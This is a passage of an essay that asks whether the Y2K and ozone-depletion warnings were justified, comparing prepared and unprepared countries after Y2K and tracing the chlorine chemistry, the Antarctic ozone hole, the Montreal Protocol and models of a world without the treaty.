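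The two views differ on a warning whose record contains only a strong response and a quiet outcome. Lakatos would give the theory no credit until it predicted something new. Bayesian updating would barely change anyone's belief. Two councillors who began at 10% and 90% would each move by less than one percentage point, so the council would still be arguing about how plausible the hazard seemed at the start.

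## Y2K: did those who did little fare worse?

The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, allows a comparison because some countries and firms spent heavily on repairs and others did little. If the danger was as great as the warnings said, those that did little should have had a much worse January 2000 than the rest.

### Two missing digits

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive, and few expected their programs to last until 2000. A computer that takes 00 to mean 1900 can sort, compare and subtract dates incorrectly. In January 2000, payroll software at an opera house in Berlin treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. The example comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led Deloitte's consulting work on the problem.

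Some faults were due to appear well before the new year. In 1986 the security engineer Ross Anderson worked for a British bank that was installing an accounting package with two-digit dates. His manager worked out that 180-day deposits would start to fail 180 days before the end of 1999, then 90-day deposits, and finally current accounts. The bank refused to change its plans, as Anderson recalls in *The Millennium Bug* (1999), and later spent a fortune on repairs.

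Programmers could expand every year to four digits, which was thorough but slow. They could also keep two-digit years and have the program treat 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, or they could replace the whole system. The more frightening possibility was that "embedded" chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical machines, also had the fault, because nobody could easily rewrite their code.

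The US Commerce Department put American spending on Y2K at about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. It also cites worldwide estimates ranging from $320 billion, by the research firm IDC, to $500 billion, by a journalist at *Newsweek*. These figures are rough, and some of the money bought equipment that firms would soon have needed anyway.

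### A forecast that named the losers

In October 1998 Lou Marcoccio of the research firm Gartner told the committee what share of companies in each country would have at least one "mission-critical" failure, meaning one likely to interrupt the business. Gartner had surveyed 15,000 companies in 87 countries and sorted the countries into four groups. For most countries in the table, the group comes from *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999), the record of that hearing. Computerworld reported South Korea's group, and its article *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely* gave Russia's.

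| Companies expected to have a mission-critical failure | Some countries in the group |
|---|---|
| 15% | United States, Australia, Canada |
| 33% | France, Brazil, South Korea |
| 50% | Germany, Japan |
| 66% | Russia, China |

By these figures, a Russian company was more than four times as likely as an American one to have a serious failure. The senators also heard that 700,000 small American firms were at risk of closing or being crippled. In September 1999 the committee was particularly worried about China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Taskforce 2000, a British body, advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

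Very little happened. By 4 January, 142 countries had reported to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations had helped to set up. *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the center's director mentioned two outages, one of them a failed temperature gauge at an aluminium plant in Venezuela. More faults came to light over the next few weeks.

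| | Signs of poor preparation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | The national committee first met in February 1999 | Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, and a court in Bari lost its 1999 data |
| **Russia** | Reactor monitoring systems were still unrepaired in spring 1999 | A boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating |
| **South Korea** | Anderson heard that firms there were doing nothing | About 900 families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear in 1900 |
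| **Small firms** | In early 1999, half of small and medium-sized American businesses had yet to address the problem | Over 15% of small French firms had malfunctions, as did about 5% of private British firms |

The Senate committee could not check every incident or confirm that the date fault had caused it. Even if every report was accurate, the list falls far short of what Gartner predicted. Gartner had expected a third of French companies to have a mission-critical failure, while the 15% covers malfunctions of any kind. Its forecast covered several years, so January alone could not refute it, but the committee found no sign that the remaining failures were coming.

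The countries that had prepared also had faults. In the United States, some Medicare payments arrived a day late and some credit card companies billed customers twice. In one of the more serious American failures, the Pentagon could not process intelligence from its satellites for two and a half hours because, as Thomas explains, someone had botched the fix.

### Quiggin's case that the money was wasted

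The Australian economist John Quiggin wrote sceptical newspaper columns about Y2K in 1999. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems and had useful side effects, but argues that most of the money was wasted. His main evidence is that little went wrong even where people had done almost nothing to prepare.

Officials had replied that such places depended less on computers. Quiggin thinks this may be true of very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that, on the standard account, less advanced countries should have suffered most because they relied more on old machines and old code.

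Quiggin also argues that people could have predicted this. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as companies began to process dates in 2000. That implies roughly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was zero.

This is a good use of an intermediate prediction. If each failure had a 35% chance of coming early, the chance that ten serious failures would all come in 2000 is 0.65 to the power of ten, or about 1%. But firms that had made their repairs should have had a quiet 1999 even if the danger was real, so only the unprepared firms test the prediction, and Quiggin doesn't say how many there were. At least one failure did come early. Just before the new year, card machines made by the British firm Racal began to reject valid credit cards, and shops claimed to have lost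 $5 million in sales. Gartner also expected most embedded chip failures to happen within seconds of midnight, so a quiet 1999 was little evidence about those.

Quiggin's alternative was to "fix on failure", leaving most systems alone and repairing whatever broke. He made an exception for the few that had to run without interruption, such as an aircraft's navigation system. Most small businesses seem to have used fix on failure successfully. Surveys before the new year also found that over 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, and the public had noticed hardly any of them.

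Gartner's Marcoccio said that getting a business running again after a mission-critical failure would cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million. The $100 billion that Americans spent on prevention would have paid for about 29,000 of the most expensive recoveries, or five million of the cheapest. Not counting lost sales and any injuries, the repairs had to prevent roughly that many failures to be worth the money.

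Fixing systems after they fail works only if somebody notices the failure. From January to May 2000, a computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which it used to estimate the chance that a baby had Down's syndrome. It wrongly classed 150 high-risk women as low-risk. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd, but thought the mix of patients had changed. Quiggin's exception for systems that must run continuously would probably not have covered this computer, which caused harm by running with the error but could have stopped for a day without harming anyone.

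Quiggin's explanation for the overspending also affects how fair the comparison is. Managers who suggested waiting would get little credit if all went well and a lot of blame, perhaps a lawsuit, if it didn't, while those who repaired everything were safe either way. Lawsuits are a greater threat in English-speaking countries, and he thinks this is partly why most of the concern was there. If he is right, the heavy spenders were partly protecting themselves from lawsuits and weren't necessarily the ones in most danger. That makes the comparison fairer than one between treated and untreated patients, where doctors have usually chosen the sickest for treatment.

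### The Senate committee's reply

The committee's final report called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", but maintained that the American spending had been necessary. It suggested several reasons why countries that seemed unprepared had so little disruption.

Most importantly, the countries that seemed to have done little were better prepared than they looked. The United Nations held its first meeting on Y2K in December 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates, and John Koskinen, the American official in charge of Y2K, thought that half of them probably weren't sure why they were there. By the second meeting, in June 1999, nearly every country had a serious programme. Multinational companies had started much earlier. When Italy's coordinator began to check with the main utilities in 1999, they told him, "It's been fixed." *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*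 (Umpleby, 2001) concludes that multinationals had been working with the utilities and that nobody had thought to inform the government.

Spending figures also indicate that Italy did prepare for Y2K. IDC estimated that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999. The International Y2K Cooperation Center put this at $97 per telephone line, using lines as a crude measure of how much technology a country had. The figure was $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Italy probably lagged further behind the United States over the whole decade, because 1999 accounted for only about a quarter of IDC's estimate of total American spending.

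The claim that late repairs saved Italy is hard to reconcile with Gartner's estimate of how long repairs would take. Marcoccio had told the committee that a medium-sized organisation needed 30 months on average to repair its critical systems. At that rate, one that began in January 1999 would have finished in the middle of 2001. If late repairs did save Italy, they were much quicker than the warning assumed.

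There is evidence that those who did little benefited from work done by others. In 1996 experts put the cost of repairing business software at $1 or $2 a line and expected it to pass $4 by 1998, but Thomas says automated tools cut it to a few cents. Umpleby reports that only six to eight manufacturers made the systems that balance loads in power, water and gas networks, so a few suppliers could find the faults for everyone. The Conversation likewise says that software patches protected people who had made no preparations.

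Quiggin responds by asking why Australia didn't wait and borrow the fixes too, if that was safe. Someone had to go first, but it didn't have to be every bank, school and government department in the English-speaking world. The idea that fixes could be borrowed also fits badly with the original warning, which had people checking huge numbers of devices one by one.

The committee's next two explanations support Quiggin's case more than the committee's. Many organisations abroad set their computers' clocks back to an earlier year. This was temporary, but a machine that works well when set to the wrong year was never going to fail dangerously for lack of the right one. Others, such as power stations in Russia and Ukraine, successfully switched to manual operation, which is a kind of fix on failure.

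The last explanation was that people hid their problems. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, told the Senate that some people had later denied their problems out of embarrassment, according to the Deseret News. No doubt many small faults went unrecorded. But a company can hide a wrong invoice much more easily than a country can hide a long power cut. The 32 countries included Australia, Canada and Britain, which had prepared thoroughly, so we can't assume that the unreported problems were mainly in unprepared places.

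### Same program, with and without the upgrade

National comparisons are messy because countries differ in many ways. The committee's list of faults includes some cleaner comparisons, between users of the same product who had installed the repair and those who had not.

CyberCash, a company whose software processed card payments, had offered shops a free upgrade. Shops that did not install it charged some customers more than once for the same purchase. Retailers who hadn't updated a similar product, ICVerify, could not settle the day's card payments after closing. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to all its accounts because it had not upgraded its bookkeeping program. The systems that ran the lifts and air conditioning in government buildings in Kazakhstan failed because they had not been upgraded.

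In these cases, people who did nothing did fare worse. Since the product was the same, the difference is hard to explain except by the repair. But the harm was mostly a nuisance, and each repair was cheap. These cases support the claim that the faults were real, but not the claim that they threatened civilization.

### Chips, software and foreign collapse

People who ask whether the Y2K warning was right are asking about several claims at once, and the evidence on each is different.

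The claim about embedded chips was wrong. The committee reports that in late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of chips would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. If 30 billion chips were in use, as some people said, that rate meant 300,000 failures rather than 600 to 900 million. The tests measured how the chips themselves behaved, so repairs prompted by the warning don't explain why the projection was too high.

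The better figure had been available since October 1998, when Marcoccio told the same committee that about one embedded controller in 100,000 (0.001%) would fail. Quiggin argues that a low rate was to be expected. A device that depended on the right date would stop working whenever someone changed its battery, so a sensible designer would avoid building one.

Some higher figures measured other things. The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable controllers, which are small industrial computers with their own software. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three, had a fault. According to a British government brochure, around 5% of embedded systems had failed compliance tests. But a machine could fail such a test just by printing the wrong year and still do its job.

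The claim about business software was true. By March 1998, 37% of a group of 128 large American companies had already had Y2K problems, up from 7% three months earlier, according to a U.S. Senate report of February 1999. Engineers could also test the claim in a way that is impossible with most disaster warnings. They could set the clock forward in one building, on a day they chose, and stand by for problems. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system shut down and would let nobody in or out. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried it in 1998, its computers shut down the reactor.

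Such tests show that the faults existed, but not how much harm they would have done across a whole economy. Umpleby reports that 80% of the failures were insignificant, 16% caused brief interruptions and 4% caused significant ones. Those failures were the ones left after the repairs, and companies had presumably fixed the most dangerous faults first, so the share of serious failures could well have been higher without repairs.

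The forecasts of widespread breakdown abroad were wrong too, though here the warners have a partial excuse. Marcoccio's forecast was unconditional, but Bennett's applied only if "nothing is done in the 450 days remaining", and a good deal was done. In December 1999, Government Executive (1999) reported that the International Y2K Cooperation Center expected only a moderate impact, so some of the people closest to the problem had lowered their forecasts before the date.

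### Insurance and luck

Several defenders argue that the spending was right given what people knew. In *Approaching Midnight*, the historian Zachary Loeb (2023) objects to the "condescension of hindsight" in now dismissing Y2K as a mere panic, and emphasises how much work the repairs took and how uncertain everyone was. His argument is a fair defence of the people who had to decide in 1997 or 1998, but a weaker defence of those who still wanted to check every microwave oven late in 1999.

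Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, says in *Y2K aftermath* that those who did little were lucky, like someone without fire insurance whose house doesn't burn down. Luck might explain why a few firms escaped, but Gartner had predicted that between a third and two-thirds of companies in the less prepared countries would have a serious failure. If forecasters expect half the houses in a town to burn and hardly any do, they probably overestimated the risk.

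Guenier partly admits this. He finds it hard to believe that every organisation finished on time and missed nothing important, and writes that this "just doesn't fit with usual experience of big projects". Large software projects are often late and sometimes fail completely. If unrepaired faults were usually disastrous, even the countries that worked hardest should have had a few disasters from faults they missed. Thomas, who considers the repairs a great success, also accepts that people exaggerated the threat "to some extent", partly to sell equipment and partly to get attention.

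### Scoring Anderson's forecast

Anderson had moved to Cambridge University by the 1990s, and at a seminar there in July 1998 he gave probabilities for what he expected to happen. He later said they were fairly typical of what engineers working on the problem thought at the time. He had allowed for the repairs he knew companies were making, so it is fair to score his estimates by the outcome.

With four possibilities, the Brier score adds up the squared error for each, so the worst possible total is 2.

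| What might happen | Anderson's probability | Did it happen? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious disruption across Britain** | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| **Lesser disruption, such as to local utilities** | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| **Disruption caused indirectly by failures overseas** | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| **No measurable damage to the economy** | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
| **Total** | 100% | | 1.025 |

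Anderson did worse than someone who knew nothing and gave each possibility 25%, who would have scored 0.75. A single forecast isn't much to judge him by, but he clearly went wrong about other countries, as Gartner and the Senate committee did. He gave only 20% to direct disruption in Britain, and on that question alone he would have scored a respectable 0.04.

He had thought the most likely route was a fall in share prices set off by business failures abroad. Share prices did start to fall in March 2000, but there had been no wave of computer failures abroad to cause it.

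His mistake about other countries came from sound reasoning. He saw that British companies such as BT and Unilever were each spending over £100 million while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing. He wrote that they "could not both be right", so either consultants were fleecing British industry or those countries faced severe disruption. In July 1998 he thought disruption was more likely.

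In 1996, partly because of Y2K, he bought a secluded house in the country with a wood stove and a well. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

### An audit before the date

Anderson changed his mind because of an audit. Cambridge University has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which together treat patients, run particle accelerators, fly survey aircraft and let rooms. He thought they were a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations. In 1998 each began to list its systems and test them or ask the supplier about them.

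Most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the rest into five kinds:

1. Machines that would work once someone reset the date in January, mostly personal computers.
2. Machines whose failure didn't matter to their users, such as a heart monitor that would put the wrong date on a tape that doctors read straight away.
3. Instruments that researchers had built themselves, which would inconvenience nobody else.
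4. Machines that would have failed without a software patch, for which the maker had supplied one in time. These included all the affected major capital equipment.
5. Machines that would fail and that nobody could patch, so the university replaced them. These included some laboratory radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

Anderson could not find a fault in the last group that would have caused a catastrophe if it had gone unnoticed until January. If an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. The old central accounting system was more of a worry because the project to replace it had run late, but the staff had patched it and could write cheques by hand. He concluded that if the university had done nothing, it "would not have been much worse off".

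This evidence is unusually good because Anderson examined the faults themselves and worked out what each would have done, while others inferred what would have happened without repairs by comparing countries. He also published on 11 December 1999, three weeks before anyone knew the outcome, so he could not have fitted his conclusion to it. He thought the departments had, if anything, overstated their problems. For example, one claimed to need a new microwave oven for its staff room.

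The audit has limits. The departments assessed themselves. The makers of the expensive equipment had written patches for all their customers, so Cambridge departments that did nothing still benefited from work done elsewhere. A university also does not run a power grid or clearing bank, and Anderson did not claim that his findings applied to those. He still thought a big company might collapse, and expected some major industrial accidents abroad.

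### The systems nobody left alone

Little went wrong in January at firms that had not prepared. Together with the audit, this suggests that most small and medium-sized organisations could safely have waited, as long as suppliers kept issuing patches and somebody checked for errors as hard to notice as the one in Sheffield.

There is no comparison group for large banks, telephone networks, air traffic control and power grids, because their owners repaired them nearly everywhere, even in countries that seemed to be doing little. The good fortune of Italian shopkeepers doesn't show that these systems could safely have been left unrepaired. Anderson's old bank, for example, would have lost its current accounts at midnight if it had not repaired its software.

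Quiggin agrees that such systems needed the work. In *Y2K*, a blog post written twenty-five years after the event, he says that programmers in large organisations fixed plenty of bugs and that their repairs were completely effective. He objects to the money spent on everything else. Its share of the total is unknown because governments did not try to find out how much was spent on critical systems and how much on the rest. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its official account of the results was 17 pages long and did not compare costs and benefits.

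## Ozone: was the mechanism confirmed before the worst damage?

After Y2K, researchers could compare Italy with Australia, but every country shares the ozone layer, so the evidence on ozone has to come from the steps linking chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to harm. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer. Scientists could measure most of these steps separately, and they measured the first few before anyone had noticed the ozone layer thinning.

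### Chlorine in theory and in the air

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. In *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, showed why this could be a problem. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they last for decades and eventually reach heights where the sunlight contains enough ultraviolet to break them up. Each chlorine atom (Cl) that escapes then takes part in two reactions:

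1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone (O₃) in a cycle of two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, and releases the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before some other reaction binds it in a less reactive compound.

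Scientists could test the theory right away. If ultraviolet light breaks down CFCs, they should become scarcer with height, and balloon measurements in 1975 showed that they did. The theory also implied that the stratosphere should contain chlorine monoxide (ClO), which the atmospheric chemist James Anderson detected in 1976 with an instrument that descended by parachute. Some critics objected that volcanoes and sea spray release far more chlorine than spray cans, but rain washes out most of that chlorine because it dissolves in water. Scientists also found hydrogen fluoride in the stratosphere, where it has almost no natural source but forms when CFCs break down.

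These intermediate predictions supported the mechanism but did not settle how much ozone the world would lose. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated the eventual loss if CFC emissions continued at about their 1970s rate.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept finding new reactions and remeasuring old ones. Accounting for chlorine nitrate, a compound that stores chlorine harmlessly, lowered the estimate before the 1976 report. A new measurement of how fast nitric oxide reacts with another trace gas then roughly doubled it. Chlorine destroyed ozone in all these calculations, but the best estimate of the damage fell by at least three-quarters between 1979 and 1984. Someone judging the warning in 1984 could reasonably have called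 it exaggerated. The United States and a few other countries had already banned CFCs from most spray cans, but worldwide demand for them in refrigerators, foams and electronics was growing.

### The hole over Halley

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported ozone measurements from Halley, a research station on the Antarctic coast. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at sea-level pressure. Halley's October average fell from about 300 units in the 1960s to about 200 by 1984, and the loss returned every spring. A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but the software had flagged such low readings as probable errors.

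No model had predicted the ozone hole. Models at the time projected small losses, mostly about 40 kilometres up, but the hole was at roughly 12 to 20 kilometres. At that height the weak spring sunlight produces very few free oxygen atoms, so the second of Molina and Rowland's reactions almost stops. Two compounds that do not destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), should also have held most of the chlorine.

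In 1986 Susan Solomon, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), proposed an explanation with Rowland and two other colleagues. The Antarctic stratosphere gets so cold in winter that thin clouds form there, although the air is extremely dry. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two harmless compounds can react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particle and the chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes. When the sun comes back in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which attack ozone and form ClO. Luisa and Mario Molina then found a way for the destruction to continue without loose oxygen atoms:

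1. ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
2. Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
3. 2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Together, the three steps turn two molecules of ozone into three of oxygen and regenerate the ClO. Because two ClO molecules must meet in the first step, doubling the amount of ClO makes that step four times as fast. This helps explain why the hole deepened so quickly while chlorine was rising fairly steadily.

### The flights from Punta Arenas

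Other scientists had explanations that did not involve CFCs. Some thought air with little ozone was rising from below. Others thought an active Sun had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. These two explanations and the CFC explanation implied different things about the air inside the hole.

| Explanation | What the air should contain | What instruments found in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
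| **Chlorine freed on clouds** | A lot of ClO and little nitrogen oxide | Both |
| **Air rising from below** | A lot of nitrous oxide, which comes from the ground | Little nitrous oxide, a sign that the air had sunk |
| **Nitrogen oxides from an active Sun** | A lot of nitrogen oxide | Very little |

Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica in 1986, and measurements from the ground pointed to chlorine as the cause. A year later, NASA pilots tested this more directly by flying a converted spy plane into the hole at about 18 kilometres. The plane flew from Punta Arenas in southern Chile and carried an instrument James Anderson had built to measure chlorine monoxide (ClO).

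On 23 August 1987, ClO inside the polar air was already roughly a hundred times its usual level at that height, but there was still nearly as much ozone inside as outside. By 16 September, ozone inside had dropped to less than half the level outside, and it changed sharply where ClO did. Polar air might have been rich in ClO and poor in ozone for unrelated reasons, so it matters that the August flight found high ClO before most of the ozone had gone. Reaction rates measured in the laboratory also accounted for most of the speed of the ozone loss, though with wide margins of error.

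By Lakatos's standard, this was a progressive change. Scientists kept the core of the theory, that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, and gave up the assumption that the important reactions happen only between gases. Solomon and her colleagues had designed the cloud hypothesis to explain the hole, so the hole can't count in its favour. But they proposed it before anyone had made the ClO measurements, and neither rival explanation gave any reason to expect such high levels.

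The original theory deserves less credit. Molina and Rowland identified the cause, but nobody who used their chemistry foresaw its most dramatic effect, the Antarctic ozone hole. The models predicted too little damage, but that is no reason to think that other warnings also err on the low side.

The cloud theory also predicts different ozone losses at the two poles. The Arctic stratosphere contains about as much chlorine as the Antarctic but is usually warmer, so it has fewer clouds. If the theory is right, the Arctic should lose a lot of ozone only in cold years. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, report a loss of about 35% in cold Arctic years such as 1994/95 and essentially none in warm years without the clouds. The warm years are almost a comparison group, although their winds also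 differed from those in the cold years.

### A treaty signed before the results

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as the flight that found the steep drop in ozone, so they had not seen its results. The theory they acted on had passed many tests, but its explanation of the ozone hole was still disputed.

The treaty as first agreed would not have been enough. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, but CFCs last so long that emissions had to fall by roughly 85% just to stop their concentrations from rising. If governments had stopped there, anyone who later credited the treaty with saving the ozone layer would have contradicted the theory behind the warnings. In 1990, after the flights had confirmed the mechanism, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought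 the deadline forward. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

Scientists confirmed the mechanism after the ozone hole had opened but before the worst of the damage. Chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in 1993, and the hole reached its largest recorded extent in September 2000.

### Modelling a world without the treaty

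Scientists estimate what the treaty prevented with "world avoided" models. The best-known example is *What would have happened to the ozone layer…?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009). The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. **Choose the emissions.** Production of 11 chemicals, including the main CFCs, grows by 3% a year from 1974. CFC production had been growing by 12 to 17% a year before then.
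2. **Work out the chlorine.** It reaches 9 parts per billion at the surface in 2012 and in the upper stratosphere in about 2019. The real surface peak was about 3.6.
3. **Run the chemistry.** The model divides the atmosphere into boxes, in 55 layers up to 80 kilometres. It moves 35 gases between them, calculates their reactions and forms polar clouds wherever the air is cold enough.
4. **Let the ozone loss change the weather.** Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight. With less of it the stratosphere cools, the winds shift and more clouds can form.
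5. **Compare the result with other runs.** One run uses the real gases, and another keeps chlorine at its 1960 level.

In the run without regulation, global ozone is 17% lower in 2020 than in 1980, and 67% lower in 2065. The polar holes last all year. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays about constant until 2053, then collapses to almost nothing in five years because the air there has become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, sunburning radiation in summer at northern middle latitudes has more than doubled.

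Chipperfield and colleagues asked a more modest question.

| | Newman and colleagues | Chipperfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **What they removed** | The 1974 warning and everything that followed | Only the treaty |
| **Growth in production** | 3% a year from 1974 | 3% a year from 1987 |
| **Weather** | Simulated | Real, from 1979 to 2013 |
| **Last year** | 2065 | 2013 |

In their model, a deep hole forms over the Arctic in the spring of 2011, with ozone falling below 120 Dobson units. The real minimum was about 230, and scientists usually count only values below 220 as a hole. By 2013, the modelled Antarctic hole is about 40% larger than the real one, and the loss at northern middle latitudes has more than doubled, to about 15%.

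Neither run can show that chlorine destroys ozone, because the modellers built that into both. The evidence that the model works comes from giving it the gases people actually released and comparing its results with observations, much as Hausfather and colleagues corrected old climate projections for actual emissions. With those gases, the model in Chipperfield and colleagues' study comes within a few Dobson units of the observations at middle latitudes and reproduces the 2011 Arctic minimum. But modellers have spent decades improving such models against observations, so a good match with the past is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

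### Which assumptions matter most

The growth rate of production has the largest effect on when the damage comes. Growth of 3% a year from 1974 to 2065 multiplies annual production by almost 15, while growth of 1% would multiply it by only about 2.5. Newman and colleagues describe two earlier studies that estimated when stratospheric chlorine would reach the same 9 parts per billion. One assumed growth of 5 to 7% and projected that level by about 2002, while the other projected it for about 2030.

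The assumption that nobody would have reacted is more doubtful. Even without Molina and Rowland's warning, Farman's team would have been measuring ozone at Halley, and people would presumably have looked for the cause when it began to vanish. Chipperfield and colleagues consider it "quite unlikely" that emissions would have grown unchecked until the middle of this century as the evidence mounted. The 67% describes what would have happened if people had kept producing the chemicals despite that evidence, so it probably overstates the benefit of the warning.

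The chemistry matters less over short periods. But by the 2050s the simulated chlorine is far above any observed level, so the model is extrapolating. Newman and colleagues got similar results from a second, simpler model, which is some reassurance, although both models rely on much the same chemistry. Universe Today's *Ozone Success Story* quotes Richard Stolarski, a co-author, as saying that the quantities "may not be absolutely correct" but the basic results were clear. That seems fair for the direction and rough scale of the damage. The estimates for 2013 are more reliable than those for 2065 because they assume only 26 years of growth and use real weather.

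Ground measurements of ultraviolet light test a later step. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, by Richard McKenzie and colleagues, found that daily maximum levels had stayed about constant for some 20 years, whereas models without the treaty gave a rise of about 20% at middle latitudes since the early 1990s. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, a later review, says that the readings came from 17 sites, most of them with clean air, and matched the models that included the treaty. But the models with and without the treaty both assume that CFCs are harmful. Someone who thought CFCs were harmless would also have expected constant readings, and no high-quality measurements from before the early 1990s exist to show whether ultraviolet light rose while ozone was falling.

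### When someone went back to making CFC-11

If CFCs caused the damage, the ozone layer should recover as they disappear and be damaged again if people resume making them. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11, one of the most important CFCs, was declining only about half as fast as it had before 2012. Emissions must have risen by about a quarter, although governments were reporting almost no production. Researchers using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan later traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers had been using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

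This was a partial withdrawal of the remedy, but it tested only the first step of the theory, the link between production and the concentration of the gas in the air. The concentration responded to new production as the theory implied, and precisely enough to reveal undeclared factories. The extra gas was too little, and the episode too short, to distinguish any effect on ozone from the year-to-year changes caused by weather.

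A 2025 study in *Nature*, by Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues, tested the later step from chlorine to ozone. They used a "fingerprint" method from climate research:

1. They simulated many versions of the Antarctic atmosphere with ozone-depleting chemicals declining, to find the months and heights at which ozone should recover.
2. They used simulations to estimate what patterns natural variation could produce by itself.
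3. They compared both with satellite measurements from 2005 onwards.

The expected pattern became clearer over the years and was strongest in 2018, when the team could say with 95% confidence that the decline in the chemicals was the main cause of the recovery. Chance is much less likely to produce a matching pattern across months and heights than a single upward trend. However, the method relies on models to estimate the size of natural variation, and a run of large holes began in 2020. In 2023, Hannah Kessenich and colleagues at the University of Otago reported that ozone in the core of the hole was still declining in mid-spring. Other scientists blamed unusual conditions in those years, including smoke from Australian bushfires and a volcanic eruption, and criticised Kessenich's team for leaving out two years with small holes.

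The last two ozone holes show why the size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Scientists who already accept the theory estimate that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. Their estimate explains why the 2026 hole doesn't refute the recovery, but it adds little independent support for it.

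### When the ozone layer should recover

International panels of scientists assess the ozone layer every four years. The executive summary of the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) is out, and the full report is due at the end of December. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the latest complete assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued.

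Those dates may be too early. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that about 3.6% now escapes and that the use of these chemicals rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

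These dates are predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If chlorine keeps falling for decades and the Antarctic hole doesn't shrink, even after scientists allow for the weather, that will be serious evidence against the theory.

### "A predicted disaster that did not happen"

Some people still remember the ozone warnings as a false alarm. In 2025, the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution that a critic of one of his papers had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok answered that the Montreal Protocol was part of the reason the disaster did not happen.

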